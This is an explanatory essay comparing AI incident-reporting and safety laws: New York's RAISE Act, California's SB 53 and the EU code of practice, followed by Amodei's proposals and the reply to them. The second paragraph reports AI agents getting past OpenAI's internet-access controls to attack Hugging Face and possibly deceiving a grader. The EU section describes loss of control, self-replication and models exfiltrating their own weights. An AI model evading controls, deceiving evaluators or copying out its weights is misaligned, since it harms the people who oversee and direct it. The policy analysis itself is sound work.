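New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the version the legislature first passed, a model acting without a user's request could have counted as a safety incident if this was evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's.

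The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the wording matters. No deaths or injuries are known, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents got past OpenAI's controls on internet access, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only an automated grader. They could also dispute whether a hacking test with the safeguards switched off was "designed to elicit" what the agents did. New York's original wording would have fitted the case better, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

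The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess, including loss of control and cyber offence. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists self-replication as one possible cause. Cyber offence covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier or more damaging.

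For each risk, a company must define tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. A signatory therefore has to consider self-replication even if its own policy has no threshold for it. The code also requires companies to report certain events. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights.

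| Rule | What triggers it | Type of trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | Training compute and revenue | Size | Publish a framework with the company's own thresholds, and follow it |
| SB 53, incidents | Serious harm, or deception that shows higher risk | Event | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| RAISE Act, incidents | Much the same as in SB 53 | Event | Report within 72 hours |
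| EU code, risk tiers | Levels that the company defines | Mainly capability | Assess the risk and keep it acceptable |
| EU code, incidents | Serious harm or a serious security breach | Event | First report within 2 to 15 days |

No government set any of the capability thresholds in the table. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The fines also give companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

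The companies have also separated their legal documents from their more ambitious policies. OpenAI offers its *Frontier Governance Framework* for compliance with SB 53 and the EU code. When it announced the framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework. A company that breaks a promise in its better-known policy therefore does not necessarily break the law.

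### Amodei's proposals and the reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could stop a training run it considered too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

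These proposals follow from the argument behind Anthropic's current policy. If one company can't safely slow down alone, a law that binds every company solves the problem. The wait would also be a delay triggered by capability, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack. Somebody would have to define "much stronger", and the disputes over Anthropic's own research threshold suggest that would be hard.

The length of task that agents can handle currently doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows by roughly 45–80% in 60 to 90 days. A wait of that length would give outside evaluators time for several rounds of tests, but it is much too short to build safeguards that take eight months.

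David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation for their own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up, and a rule that slows every company may protect those already ahead.

That objection depends on whom the law would cover. SB 53 already exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. With such an exemption, the burden would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals, and the wait would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. The objection applies more strongly to the choice of standards. If the government adopted thresholds that Anthropic had written, Anthropic would have an advantage in meeting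 them and a strong interest in how officials interpreted a phrase like "much stronger".
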